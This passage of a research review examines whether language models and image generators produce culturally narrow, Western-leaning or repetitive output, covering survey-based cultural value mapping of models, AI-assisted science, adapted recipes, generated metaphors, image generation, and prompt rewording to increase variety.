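Imteyaz and colleagues looked for shared defaults by measuring how much the five tools' pages differed for the same brief, using a set of measures they call the Design Homogeneity Index. The average distance between two tools ranged from 0.119 to 0.151 for overall appearance, from 0.181 to 0.211 for layout, and from 20.6 to 39.7 for colour. Because the first two ranges are narrow, they conclude that the tools converge in appearance and layout.

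A narrow range means that every pair of tools differs by about the same amount. That would also be true if all five produced completely different pages, so it doesn't show that the pages are alike. Imteyaz and colleagues acknowledge that they have no human designs for comparison. They also told every tool to avoid external libraries, which may have made the pages more alike. Rusia and colleagues' comparison of paired briefs is better evidence that AI-built pages share layouts.

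### AI use and the range of scientific topics

Published science provides far more field data than websites do, though most of the AI used in it is not a language model. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025.

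To find papers that used AI, they trained BERT, an early language model, to recognise them from titles and abstracts. Its training examples came mainly from AI journals and conferences. It scored 0.875 against expert labels on a sample of papers, on a scale where 1 means no errors. It flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total.

This method finds papers that describe AI as part of the research, for example a neural network used to classify medical scans. It would miss a paper by a chemist who asked ChatGPT for ideas and didn't mention it. The most common methods in the flagged papers include support vector machines and convolutional neural networks, neither of which generates text.

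Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received 4.8 times as many citations, and led their first project 1.4 years earlier. Selection probably explains much of the difference in output. The study classes scientists as AI users if they have published a paper that used AI, and people who publish more have more chances to do so. If every paper had a 0.75% chance of using AI, 26% of scientists with 40 papers would count as users, compared with 3% of those with four.

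Hao and colleagues tested for selection by matching scientists with similar early-career records. One group first used AI in their third year, and the other never did. By the tenth year, the AI users were publishing 10% more papers and receiving 24% more citations. These gains are much smaller than the raw differences, and could still partly reflect funding, ambition or other factors the matching left out.

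To measure the range of topics, the researchers computed an embedding **p**ᵢ of each paper, drew 1,000 papers at random from the AI group and 1,000 from the rest, and found the centre **c** of each sample. The range is the distance from the centre to the furthest paper:

range = maxᵢ ‖**p**ᵢ − **c**‖

They repeated the draw 1,000 times in each field. The median range was 4.63% smaller for AI papers, and smaller in all six sciences. A single unusual paper can change this measure, but AI papers were also more concentrated on a separate measure of how evenly papers were spread over topics. Some of the difference may come from vocabulary, since two papers on unrelated diseases could have closer embeddings if both describe neural networks.

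According to the paper's abstract, AI use "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied by 4.63%". The figure compares two groups of papers and doesn't measure a decline over time. Adding a narrow group of papers to a broad one doesn't make the whole narrower. Science would lose topics only if researchers abandoned them to do AI work, which the comparison doesn't test.

Selection could affect topics too. AI was more common in topics whose papers often mentioned data, and this correlation rose from 0.24 before 2015 to 0.43 from 2023 onward. Scientists may simply use AI where they have enough data for it. When Hao and colleagues compared topics with similar amounts of data, AI papers still covered a smaller range, so this explanation is at best partial. But counting words such as "dataset" is a crude measure of how much data a topic has.

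A shortage of data is also a different mechanism from a chatbot's preference for common answers. Hao and colleagues found a similar pattern in papers published since 2023, but they consider those results preliminary. The study is therefore weak evidence about language models, even though it shows a similar mix of individual gains and a narrower collective range.

AI can also broaden research when it supplies data that scientists lacked. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) studied AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. After its release, basic research on proteins with no previously known structure grew by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. This comparison makes it easier to attribute the change to AlphaFold than a before-and-after count of papers would. Hill and Stein found no similar shift in early drug development.

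## Questionnaires that place models on a map of cultural values

In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o's Western defaults included pizza and Christmas. Other researchers look for cultural defaults in models' answers to questionnaires about values. Most use the World Values Survey, which has asked people in more than 100 countries about their morals and beliefs since 1981. In this research, a model's "values" are the pattern of its answers, and the term doesn't imply that the model believes anything.

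### From ten questions to a point on a map

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten of the survey's questions to map cultures on two axes. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance of foreigners and support for gender equality. The vertical axis runs from traditional values, which stress religion, family and authority, to secular ones. The questions cover happiness, trust, authority, petitions, God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, the country's main goals and the qualities children should learn.

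Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, placed models on this map in four steps:

1. They asked the model the ten questions and told it to reply only with a number or an option.
2. They standardised each answer by subtracting the human average and dividing by the human standard deviation.
3. They combined the ten results into two scores, *x* and *y*. The weights came from a principal component analysis of the human answers, which finds the combinations that vary most from person to person.
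4. They measured the distance from the model's point to each country's point:

*d* = √((*x*(model) − *x*(country))² + (*y*(model) − *y*(country))²)

Suppose, using invented coordinates, that a model is at (3.0, 1.0), one country is at (2.6, 0.7) and another is at (−1.0, −2.0). The model is √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5 units from the first country and √(4² + 3²) = 5 units from the second.

The map's two axes capture only 39% of the variation in people's answers to the ten questions, so a model and a country can occupy the same point but differ on particular questions. A country's point is also an average over many people, whereas Tao and colleagues used the model's most likely answers. A model that always rates the justifiability of homosexuality 10 out of 10 will therefore land further out on the map than a country where 10 is just the most common rating.

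### Closest to WEIRD countries

Psychologists call Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies WEIRD. People in these societies are unusual by global standards on many psychological measures, although researchers often treat them as typical humans.

*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared an OpenAI model, identified only as "GPT", with 94,278 people in 65 nations. It used 262 survey variables rather than the ten-question map, and sampled 1,000 responses from the model for each question. Overall, the model's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, while those from Ethiopia and Pakistan were among the furthest away. For 49 of the nations, the paper also used a published measure of cultural distance from the United States. The greater that distance, the less the model's answers resembled the nation's (a correlation of −0.70).

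Tao and colleagues compared the cultural values expressed by five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with those of 107 countries and territories. For most of the models, they averaged the answers across ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average human being" and "a world citizen". All five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland on the map and 4.10 from Jordan.

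In 2026 The Economist gave the survey to 25 newer models. According to Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), most were more secular and more self-expressive than even the countries in the same quarter of the map. Grok, an exception, scored high on self-expression but was more traditional than nearly every country. A developer's nationality did not reliably predict a model's position. Tunguz (2026) notes that DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, had almost the same position as GPT-4o but was far from DeepSeek V4 Flash.

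### How precise is the position?

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the mapping with 12 models and 88 countries, asking every question in English. Ten of the models received a position, all in the self-expressive half of the map. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Survival to self-expression (*x*) | Traditional to secular (*y*) |
|---|---|---|
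| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.05 | −1.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.66 | −1.51 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.72 | 3.77 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.81 | 3.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.38 | −0.60 |
| AceGPT-7B (tuned for Arabic) | none | none |

The models agree on only one of the two axes, though Nguyen and Ahmad treat the results as a replication of the Western bias. On the other axis, the models are up to 5.7 units apart, more than the distance between GPT-4o and Jordan in the earlier study. The average of the ten positions is close to Tao and colleagues' result partly because very secular and fairly traditional models cancel out.

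Nguyen and Ahmad also rewrote the instructions in a friendly tone and a combative tone, which moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.4 units but Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.1. On average, both tones moved the models further toward self-expression and secular values, so the neutral wording doesn't explain the Western lean.

To test whether such changes drown out real differences, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

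(variation across repeated runs + variation across wordings) / variation between models

The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, or 42%. The signal in this ratio is the difference between models, not between countries. If every model gave nearly the same Western answer, the signal would be tiny and a little noise would push the ratio above 1. A high ratio therefore means that a question can't reliably distinguish the models from one another, though it might still distinguish all of them from people in Jordan.

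In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 opinion questions to five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They then reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in their data. They didn't give people the altered questionnaires, so the result doesn't show that models are less consistent than people.

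Khan and colleagues also show that a questionnaire can make a model appear to have a preference. An earlier study forced GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that the model valued some nationalities above others. When Khan and colleagues added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries.

When answers are this sensitive, whether a model's nearest neighbour is Finland or Switzerland means little. The models' general lean toward self-expression is more reliable, because random instability would scatter them across both halves of the map.

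### Is the questionnaire to blame?

Nguyen and Ahmad argue that the models' Western position comes mainly from the instrument, a ten-question survey in English, and less from the training data. They reason that if the data were responsible, models built for other populations should land closer to those populations. AceGPT-7B, which was further trained on Arabic text, could not be placed on the map because it gave no usable answer about national pride in any of the 30 wordings. When they substituted a neutral value for the missing answer as an illustration, the model's nearest neighbours were in East Asia and Eastern Europe. The three Qwen2.5 models, made in China by Alibaba, also landed among the self-expression values.

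This is weak evidence against the training-data explanation. A missing position isn't evidence either way, and the illustrative position is based on little data, because AceGPT gave usable answers to only four of the 30 wordings of the question about God. Its Arabic training also came on top of earlier training. We can't tell how much of a model's corpus reflects Chinese views just because the company behind it is Chinese. Nguyen and Ahmad didn't try another language or a longer questionnaire, so they couldn't show that the instrument was the cause.

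Other studies used different questionnaires. Atari and colleagues found a Western lean with 262 variables, so the use of only ten questions can't fully explain the lean.

Language is unlikely to be the whole explanation either. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave two questionnaires to ten Chinese and ten American models in both languages. One covered moral judgments, and the other was a set of 19 ethical questions from the World Values Survey. They compared each model's answers in Chinese with those of Chinese people, and its answers in English with those of Americans. On both questionnaires, Chinese models as well as American ones resembled Americans more. On the 19 ethical questions, the average similarity to Americans was higher by 0.30, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. This gap was only about 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models. (Five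 of the 20 models refused some of these questions, so this comparison leaves them out.)

Fenech-Borg, Lekovic-Bojovic and colleagues (2025), in *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models*, report the opposite, that a Chinese model closely matched Chinese values. But their description of the method gives two Chinese models as examples and doesn't make clear which one they tested. They also asked each question only once.

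The language of the prompt changes the answers. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, found GPT more oriented toward relationships with others in Chinese than in English. In Han and Liu's *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, which used 260 survey items, answers clustered more by language than by model. These findings are compatible with Haslett and colleagues' result, because answers can change with the language without moving much closer to those of the people who speak it. For example, when Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) tested one model in several languages, its moral judgments varied but still fitted WEIRD countries best.

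The Economist found more direct evidence that training data matters when it tested Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931. Talkie rated God as extremely important, was "very proud" of its British citizenship and favoured law and order more than any of the 25 newer models. It probably differs from those models in other ways, but its corpus is the obvious explanation for answers that fit the period so well. Nguyen and Ahmad are right that the questionnaire makes a model's exact position unreliable, but it probably isn't the main reason models lean Western.

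### Prompts that ask for a particular country

Tao and colleagues also told the models to answer as an average person born and living in a given country. For GPT-4o, this cut the average distance to the named country from 2.42 to 1.57. The distance to Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But the prompt brought GPT-4o closer to only 71% of countries, and it made some of the best matches much worse. The distance to Finland, for example, rose from 0.20 to 2.43. A model can therefore match a country well by default but badly when a prompt names that country.

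*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found a different problem on six other cultural dimensions. The models gave very similar answers for all the countries, near the middle of almost every scale, which resembles contextual narrowness in design.

In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026) tried to improve on hand-written prompts. They used DSPy, a software tool that has a language model propose new instructions and keeps the ones that score best, which here meant the shortest average distance on the map. They tuned the instructions on 80% of the countries, tested them on the rest, and rotated the groups until every country had been in the test group. The table gives average distances, and its results for optimised prompts come from the method that worked best overall.

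| Model | No country named | Hand-written prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

Optimisation beat the hand-written prompt for four of the five models, but not for Llama 3.3, where "You are a citizen of [country]" worked better. The gains differed greatly between countries. With the optimised prompt, GPT-OSS 120B moved 4.29 units closer to Jordan but only 0.14 closer to the United States. These two figures include results from countries used in the tuning. Eren and colleagues caution that some prompts improved the average while worsening the match for particular countries.

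A prompt tuned to reduce distance on the map may not make the underlying answers much more like people's. Khan and colleagues also optimised prompts with DSPy, but they compared the answers to all their questions instead of two summary scores. The models' answers still differed from people's 1.94 times as much as answers from different countries differed from one another. Asking people in another country would have been a better way to predict Jordanians' answers than asking the model.

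A closer cultural match isn't always desirable either. In *Should LLMs Be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia tested five models for closeness to the values of WEIRD countries and for conflict with human rights principles. According to Eren and colleagues' summary, the models furthest from WEIRD values gave more culturally varied answers, but those answers were more likely to conflict with human rights.

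### From survey answers to designs

None of these studies compares a model's position on the map with the designs it produces. Tao and colleagues warn that a model's survey answers may not predict what it does in everyday use, even though people's answers to such surveys correlate with some of their behaviour. Eren and colleagues say that a shorter distance on the map does not necessarily make open-ended work more culturally appropriate.

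Some indirect evidence suggests a link between a model's survey answers and its designs. Atari and colleagues asked GPT to list ten ways an average person might complete the sentence "I am…". It mostly gave personal characteristics, as people in WEIRD societies tend to, and fewer of the family and social roles that are common elsewhere. GPT-4o was close to Finland on Tao and colleagues' map, and the same model suggested Christmas to the Indian writers in Agarwal and colleagues' study. But two Western tendencies in one model don't show that one predicts the other. Both could come from the same skewed corpus, in which case changing the survey answers might not change the designs.

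*Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* looks beyond questionnaires to practical advice. It reports that models judged the same account of depression more severe in English than in Chinese, and were more likely in English to recommend that a friend see a therapist. Language can therefore affect advice as well as survey answers. The study doesn't show that a model's survey position would have predicted the difference.

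In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood put 55 World Values Survey items to Claude both as survey questions and as realistic requests for advice. Researchers could extend this method to design by mapping a range of models, giving each the Lagos bakery brief, and asking people in Lagos to rate the pages without knowing which model made them. If the map helps predict designs, models closer to Nigeria on it should get better ratings. Researchers could then use a prompt that moves a model toward Nigeria on the map and see whether its pages improve.

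Matching a country's answers on the questionnaire might not improve a model's designs at all. The ten questions cover topics such as God, abortion and petitions, and a model could match Nigerian opinion on all of them and still fill the page it is designing with references to sourdough.

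## Cultural and local narrowness in generated work

Some researchers examine the work itself, because a questionnaire can't show whether a web page or a recipe suits the place it is for. They may leave the place out of the brief and see which country's answers the result most resembles, name a place and check whether the answer changes to suit it, or ask people from that place whether the answer looks right.

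A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. When "in Lagos" is added to a brief, the model might switch to Agege bread and naira prices, and a researcher with a checklist would count that as a suitable change. Customers in Lagos might still find it odd that the page explains what Agege bread is, since they already know.

### Answers to briefs that name no country

*Metaphors We Compute By* (Chang, Qu and Li, 2026) tested whether Google's Gemini 3 Flash has a cultural default by asking it for metaphors about time, death, success, family and freedom. Each prompt named either one country (the United States, Japan, China, India or Brazil) or none, and told the model to avoid "tourist clichés". The model answered each prompt 20 times, producing 600 metaphors, all in English.

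For each concept, the researchers averaged the embeddings of the answers for each country and measured how far each average was from the average for the default answers, which had no country specified. The table shows whether the default answers were significantly closer to the American answers or to those for the other country.

| Concept | US or Japan | US or China | US or India | US or Brazil |
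|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | no difference | no difference | US | US |
| Death | no difference | US | US | US |
| Success | Japan | no difference | no difference | no difference |
| Family | no difference | no difference | no difference | no difference |
| Freedom | no difference | no difference | US | Brazil |

Six of the 20 comparisons point to an American default and two point the other way. Those two, and the result for freedom in India, only just reached significance. With 20 comparisons and a 5% chance of error in each direction, about two such results would be expected by chance, so these three are weak evidence. The other five are much stronger, but they don't show a general Western default, because the default answers were never significantly closer to the American answers than to the Japanese ones.

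The results for death may also have a simpler explanation, because averaging varied answers obscures their individual images, and two varied sets can have similar averages without reflecting the same culture. For India, 17 of the 20 death metaphors described a clay pot that shatters and releases the air inside it, and for China, most described a fallen leaf returning to its roots. The American and default answers were more varied for most concepts. Chang and colleagues also observe that the default metaphors often had no explicit link to any one culture's symbols.

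The pot comes from Indian philosophy and the leaf from an old Chinese idiom, so both images fit their countries. Naming the country made the answers local, but they varied very little within each country. If twenty Indian users had asked for such a metaphor, nearly all of them would have received the pot metaphor.

*CULTURE-GEN* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) covered far more countries with older models. GPT-4, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B completed sentences such as "For dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat", with the neighbour's nationality either omitted or drawn from 110 countries and regions. When it was omitted, the answers from GPT-4 and Mistral overlapped most with those for Western European, English-speaking and Nordic neighbours. However, an overlap doesn't always point to one culture, since Mistral associated swimming, for example, with 46 nationalities.

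The models also described some cultures as if to an outsider. They often added "traditional" for Asian, Eastern European and African neighbours, or explained a dish in brackets, as in "harira (a rich lentil soup)". For clothing, GPT-4 used "traditional" or the name of the culture in nearly every answer about several African and Asian regions. Some of those answers only repeated the nationality, so "traditional" itself appeared less often than that.

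If thin coverage in the training data were the main cause of narrow answers, models should give more varied answers for countries with more text about them. Li and colleagues checked this against an open corpus that imitates the training data of an earlier Llama model. Mistral's answers fitted the prediction on six of eight topics, but Llama 2's showed the opposite pattern on all eight. Neither model's real training data was available, so the check is inconclusive.

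Image generators show a similar default. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) tested five open models with prompts such as "Modern house in Nigeria, photorealistic". When the prompt named no country, the pictures were about as similar to American pictures (0.892) as Chinese pictures were to Korean ones (0.888). Houses and landmarks tended to look traditional for most countries, but often looked modern for the United States and when no country was named.

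A picture of breakfast has to show a particular breakfast, so relying on a default isn't always a problem. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), participants found that the prompt "standard breakfast" almost always produced bacon and eggs. Some accepted that a vague request needs a default but said it should not always be Western.

### Recipes for a named country

Adapting a recipe for another country is a small design task that requires deciding what to keep and what to change. *Can LLMs Cook Jamaican Couscous?* (Carichon, Rampa and Farnadi, 2026) compares how people and models make those decisions. It uses a collection of human recipes for 500 dishes, with versions from an average of 19 countries per dish. Eight open models, including Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 30B, wrote versions for the same countries.

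The researchers compared the words in each version with those in reference recipes for the dish. Their scores build on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrical relative of the KL divergence:

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P*‖*M*) + ½ KL(*Q*‖*M*), with *M* = ½(*P* + *Q*)

where *P* and *Q* are the word frequencies of the two texts. The result is zero when the frequencies are identical. From this they derived five kinds of novelty. "Newness" measures how many words appear or disappear, "difference" how far a version is from every known version, and "new surprise" how many unfamiliar combinations of words it contains. The other two measure the distance from a typical version and the change in how strongly words go together.

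They then tested whether novelty rose with the distance between the two countries in values, language, religion and geography. In the human recipes it did, most clearly for difference and new surprise. A Jamaican couscous, for example, should differ more from the Moroccan original than an Algerian one would. The models matched the human pattern only for newness. As distance grew, new surprise fell in all eight models, and difference either fell or barely changed.

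The ingredients in human adaptations of a dish still most resembled those of its home country's cooking, while the ingredients in the models' versions shifted toward the country named in the prompt. In the paper's example, people's Jamaican couscous combined Moroccan and Jamaican ingredients, but the model's was mostly Jamaican and kept little of the Moroccan dish. A page for a French pâtisserie opening in Lagos could have the same problem if it were full of Nigerian motifs and left out the pastries.

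The answers changed a great deal, unlike in contextual narrowness, where they hardly change. But the amount of change was unrelated to the distance between the cultures, and the answers lost parts that people kept. Even when the prompt specified a country, 15% to 40% of the recipe titles that mentioned a country named the wrong one, often a better-known neighbour, such as Morocco for Tunisia or China for Taiwan.

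Asking for a "traditional" recipe instead of a "novel" one made little consistent difference to the scores. All but one of the models also wrote recipes that were more novel than people's on all the measures, even when the recipe was for the dish's own country.

Carichon and colleagues penalised words that had already appeared, to stop the models from repeating themselves. This may have inflated that novelty by pushing the models toward unfamiliar words. Recipes need repetition, because each ingredient belongs in both the list and the instructions, so the penalty might also help explain why some models properly used fewer than a fifth of the ingredients they had listed. It is less likely to explain the missing link with cultural distance, since it applied equally to every country.

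The human baseline is also limited because its recipes are in English and skew towards cuisines that are well documented online, and some may have been simplified for foreign readers. None of the eight models was a leading commercial one.

Carichon and colleagues also examined the models with the logit lens, a technique that converts a model's intermediate calculations into word probabilities. The differences between home and foreign versions of a dish were weak in the middle layers and clearer near the final layer. The researchers conclude that the models lose cultural information as it passes through the layers. But the logit lens is often unreliable in the middle layers, which may partly explain why the differences there looked weak.

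A model may also fail to apply relevant knowledge that it has. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (Plum, Lutgen and colleagues, 2025) reviews a test that used stories about social norms in 75 countries. Even when given the relevant norm, the best model was only about 82% accurate, compared with about 95% for people. Adding local facts to a brief might therefore not be enough to make the design follow them.

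Answers can also fit some places better than others. *Richer Output for Richer Countries* (2024) analysed more than 300,000 travel recommendations and stories from five models. GPT-4's travel advice tended to be more distinctive for richer countries (a correlation of 0.4 with income per person), so a traveller to a poorer country would be more likely to get advice that could apply elsewhere. Stories set in high-income countries were 60% less likely to depict hardship than those set in low-income ones.

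### When readers prefer the average answer

Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, tested whether local readers like the morals that models draw from stories and whether those morals vary between languages. They translated plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, into 14 languages. Three readers per story and language each wrote a moral, for a total of 588. Seven models wrote morals for the same texts, instructed to respond as a native speaker from the reader's country.

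Morals from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were closer in meaning to individual readers' morals than readers of the same language were to one another. This sounds like excellent cultural fit, but a model can achieve it by always giving the average answer. Suppose people's answers are scattered independently around a centre *c*, at an average squared distance of *σ*². For two people's answers *a* and *b*, the expected squared distances are

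E‖*a* − *b*‖² = 2*σ*² and E‖*a* − *c*‖² = *σ*²

By this measure, a model that always answered *c* would be twice as close to each person as people are to one another, even though its answers would never vary.

In a separate survey, readers made more than 2,100 choices between pairs of morals for five of the stories. They consistently preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones, even those by people from their own country. When people had written both morals, readers slightly favoured the one from their own culture. Cultural fit evidently mattered, but less than whatever made GPT-4o's morals attractive, perhaps their polish or generality.

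Those preferences can hide flattening because each reader compares only two answers. Suppose 14 towns each choose between a bakery page by a local designer and one by a model. Every town might prefer the model's page, even if the 14 pages are almost the same. The morals show signs of this sameness. Answers from GPT-4o, Gemini and most of the smaller models varied less across languages than people's did. For one story, "justice" appeared in GPT-4o's answers for 12 of the 14 languages.

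Wu and Piper have good evidence that the models lose variety, but weaker evidence that the lost variety was cultural. The average similarity between human-written morals in different languages was 0.42, and it was only 0.011 higher within the same language, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Nearly all the human variety was therefore between individuals. The study also compares one model answering 14 times with 14 different people, and one person writing for 14 countries might repeat themselves too. Collecting several answers per language from each model would show whether its morals differ more between languages than within one.

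The content of the morals suggests what is missing from the average. For a Korean story, one reader wrote "Fate takes strange paths", while Gemini wrote "One must make sacrifices for others". When GPT-4o labelled the morals using a standard list of ten human values, it found none of them in 36% of the human morals, but in fewer than 3% of those by GPT-4o and Gemini. When Gemini did the labelling, the figures were much lower, at 4.8% and 0.1%, but the human morals were still more likely to contain none of the values. The models' morals stressed widely shared values such as security and benevolence, and put less emphasis on power and pleasure.

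Local judges can also notice faults that automatic scores miss. In another part of *Exposing Blindspots*, models edited pictures five times to make them better represent a country. A standard score for how well a picture matches its prompt stayed level or rose slightly, while ratings by people from that country fell sharply. The ratings combined cultural accuracy with picture quality, so some of the fall may reflect lower picture quality. A separate automatic measure of cultural accuracy also fell.

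### Facts about 12 countries

A design also contains claims about the world, such as what a festival celebrates or who founded a town. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured how varied such claims are in the output of 27 models on 155 topics, 125 of which concern historical events and public figures in 12 countries. Each model answered 200 differently worded requests on every topic, such as a request for an essay.

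The researchers used Llama 3.1 70B to split the answers into about 70 million claims. A second program grouped claims that implied each other, so that two wordings of one fact counted once. They calculated the effective number of claims from the group sizes.

A varied source needs a larger sample before its rare claims appear, so equal samples would understate its lead. To correct for this, Wright and colleagues estimated how completely each sample covered what its source could produce:

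coverage = 1 − (*f*₁/*n*) × (*n* − 1)*f*₁ / [(*n* − 1)*f*₁ + 2*f*₂]

Here *n* is the number of claims, *f*₁ the number of groups seen once and *f*₂ the number seen twice. If many groups were seen only once, many more probably remain unseen. The researchers reduced the models' samples to equal coverage before comparing them.

Up to 40 pages from a Google search gave an average of 3,110 effective claims per topic, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model, so search was 18.7% more diverse. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reports that GPT-5 gives 18.7% less varied information, but by the paper's figures it is about 16% less varied than search. The true gap is probably larger, because the sample of search results was less complete than the models' samples.

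The comparison describes what many users see collectively, and one person may still learn more from a single chatbot answer than from a single web page. The study also didn't check whether the claims were true, so invented facts raise a model's score. Small models may have scored as more varied than large ones simply because they make more mistakes.

Variety increased with newer releases in three of the four model families, all except Qwen. Schaeffer and colleagues found no such improvement in metaphors, but a model can learn more facts without using a wider range of metaphors. Progress on facts may also be uneven. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) tested two domains and found that frontier models often give only a few standard answers when many are valid.

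Letting models draw on search results raised the average effective number from about 940 to 1,600. Topics about the United States, India, Russia, France and China were among those that gained most. The gain was larger where the search results were more varied (a correlation of 0.73 across countries and general topics). The researchers ran their searches from the United States. Without search results, most countries scored about the same, but Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Brazil scored higher.

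For eight countries, the researchers also compared the models' claims with the English and local-language Wikipedia pages. Claims from the English pages were better represented for five countries, and claims from the local pages were not significantly better represented for any. All the requests were in English, so some lean toward the English pages is unsurprising. It still affects a designer who asks in English about a Brazilian festival and gets the version written by English speakers.

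### Buildings, products and interfaces

Few studies have measured generated designs for named places, and most of those on buildings test image generators. In *I Recall the Past* (2025), Chinese participants who recreated places they remembered complained that the buildings had Western features or followed a Western stereotype of Chinese architecture. Participants in *From remembering to shaping* (2026) could not get accurate Shikumen houses, a style particular to Shanghai, or local materials such as granitic plaster. Both studies report what small groups of users experienced and don't measure how often these faults occur.

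A generated building can also look right but be wrong in ways the image doesn't show. *From Clay to Code* (2026) tested three image generators on Iranian pigeon towers. The researchers judged the images themselves and found that the generators readily reproduced the towers' shapes but only partly captured how the materials and form respond to the climate. *Generative AI and the History of Architecture* (2023) found that Midjourney often showed "Swahili architecture" as damaged or deserted, although ChatGPT had described the style with words such as "vibrant". So a text model and an image model can have different biases about the same place.

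The tests can also be culturally narrow. *Architecture inside the mirage* (2026) used 30 prompts that, by its own account, favour European and American styles. A model could score well on such a test and still fail on a Shikumen house.

*What Do AI-Generated Chairs Look Like?* used ChatGPT-4o to generate 200 pictures of chairs for four countries. Thirteen of 31 features of the chairs' form differed significantly between countries, far more than chance would produce. These differences don't show that the chairs generated for each country resemble the ones people make or want there.

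There is even less evidence on interfaces. *Qualitative Evaluation of LLM-Designed GUI* (2026) describes a model that gave students bright colours and a compact toolbar when it adapted a chat interface to different users. The model responded somewhat to the user in the brief, but the study didn't vary the country. *AlignUI* (2026) collected people's interface preferences to guide a model's designs, but only from English speakers. The sparse Japanese retail site that Shin and colleagues describe is only one example.

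There seems to be no study in which people in several places judge interfaces that language models designed for them. Researchers could write 20 briefs and prepare four versions of each, three naming Lagos, Lahore or Lyon and one naming no place. Several models would build ten pages for each version, and designers living in each city would build pages from the same briefs without a model. Residents would then choose between pages without knowing who made them or for which city, and try tasks such as finding a price or placing an order.

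The most useful comparison would be between the pages a model makes for different cities. If people in Lagos liked its Lagos pages no better than its Lahore pages, the local details would be little more than decoration. Residents should also see all ten pages for a brief together, because they can't judge how repetitive the set is by choosing between two pages. The designers' pages would show how much the cities' sites need to differ, which may be less than an outsider expects.

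## Experiments that try to widen the range of answers

Testing a remedy for repetition also gives evidence about its cause. If a new instruction gets a model to produce ten different bakery pages, the model could already build them, and the repetition came from how it chose among them. This reasoning fails if the instruction itself supplies the variety. Ten prompts that each describe a different layout would get ten layouts even from a model that would never produce them without those descriptions.

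A remedy can change the wording, ideas and suitability of answers separately, and most studies measure only one or two of these. Ten pages may differ only in their slogans, or they may have ten different concepts, such as a map of delivery routes or a calendar showing when each item comes out of the oven. Ten different concepts would still be little use to a client if nine of them put customers off.

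### Rewording the request

Jiang and colleagues originally called for retraining because min-p sampling had failed to make answers more varied, but Schaeffer and colleagues consider min-p a poor test. A reanalysis of the human ratings collected by min-p's developers found no advantage over ordinary sampling in diversity or quality.

Schaeffer and colleagues changed the prompt instead. They compared "Write a metaphor about [topic]" with five rewordings. The simplest added the word "creative", and another told the model to work out what most language models would answer and then do something else. Fifteen models answered each version 50 times on each of 12 topics, giving 54,000 answers.

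The main measure was effective rank, which uses the entropy formula behind effective numbers to estimate how many directions a set of embeddings varies in. The best rewording described the model as a poet known for startling imagery. It raised effective rank from 43.7 to 120.2 for all the models' answers combined, and from an average of 17.4 to 28.9 for a single model's answers. Longer answers don't explain the gains, since the rewording with the largest gain produced the shortest answers.

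The ideas changed much less. When a language model labelled the core idea of each answer, the effective number of ideas was 3.3 with the plain prompt and 4.0 with the poet prompt, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the share of the most common idea fell from 48% of the answers that could be labelled to about 35% under the strongest rewordings. Much of the rise in effective rank may therefore reflect fresher vocabulary.

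Under the strongest rewordings, the share of answers that fitted no label roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Some of these answers may have contained new ideas that the count of ideas missed, and others may just have been obscure. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't measure quality, so the experiment can't distinguish the two.

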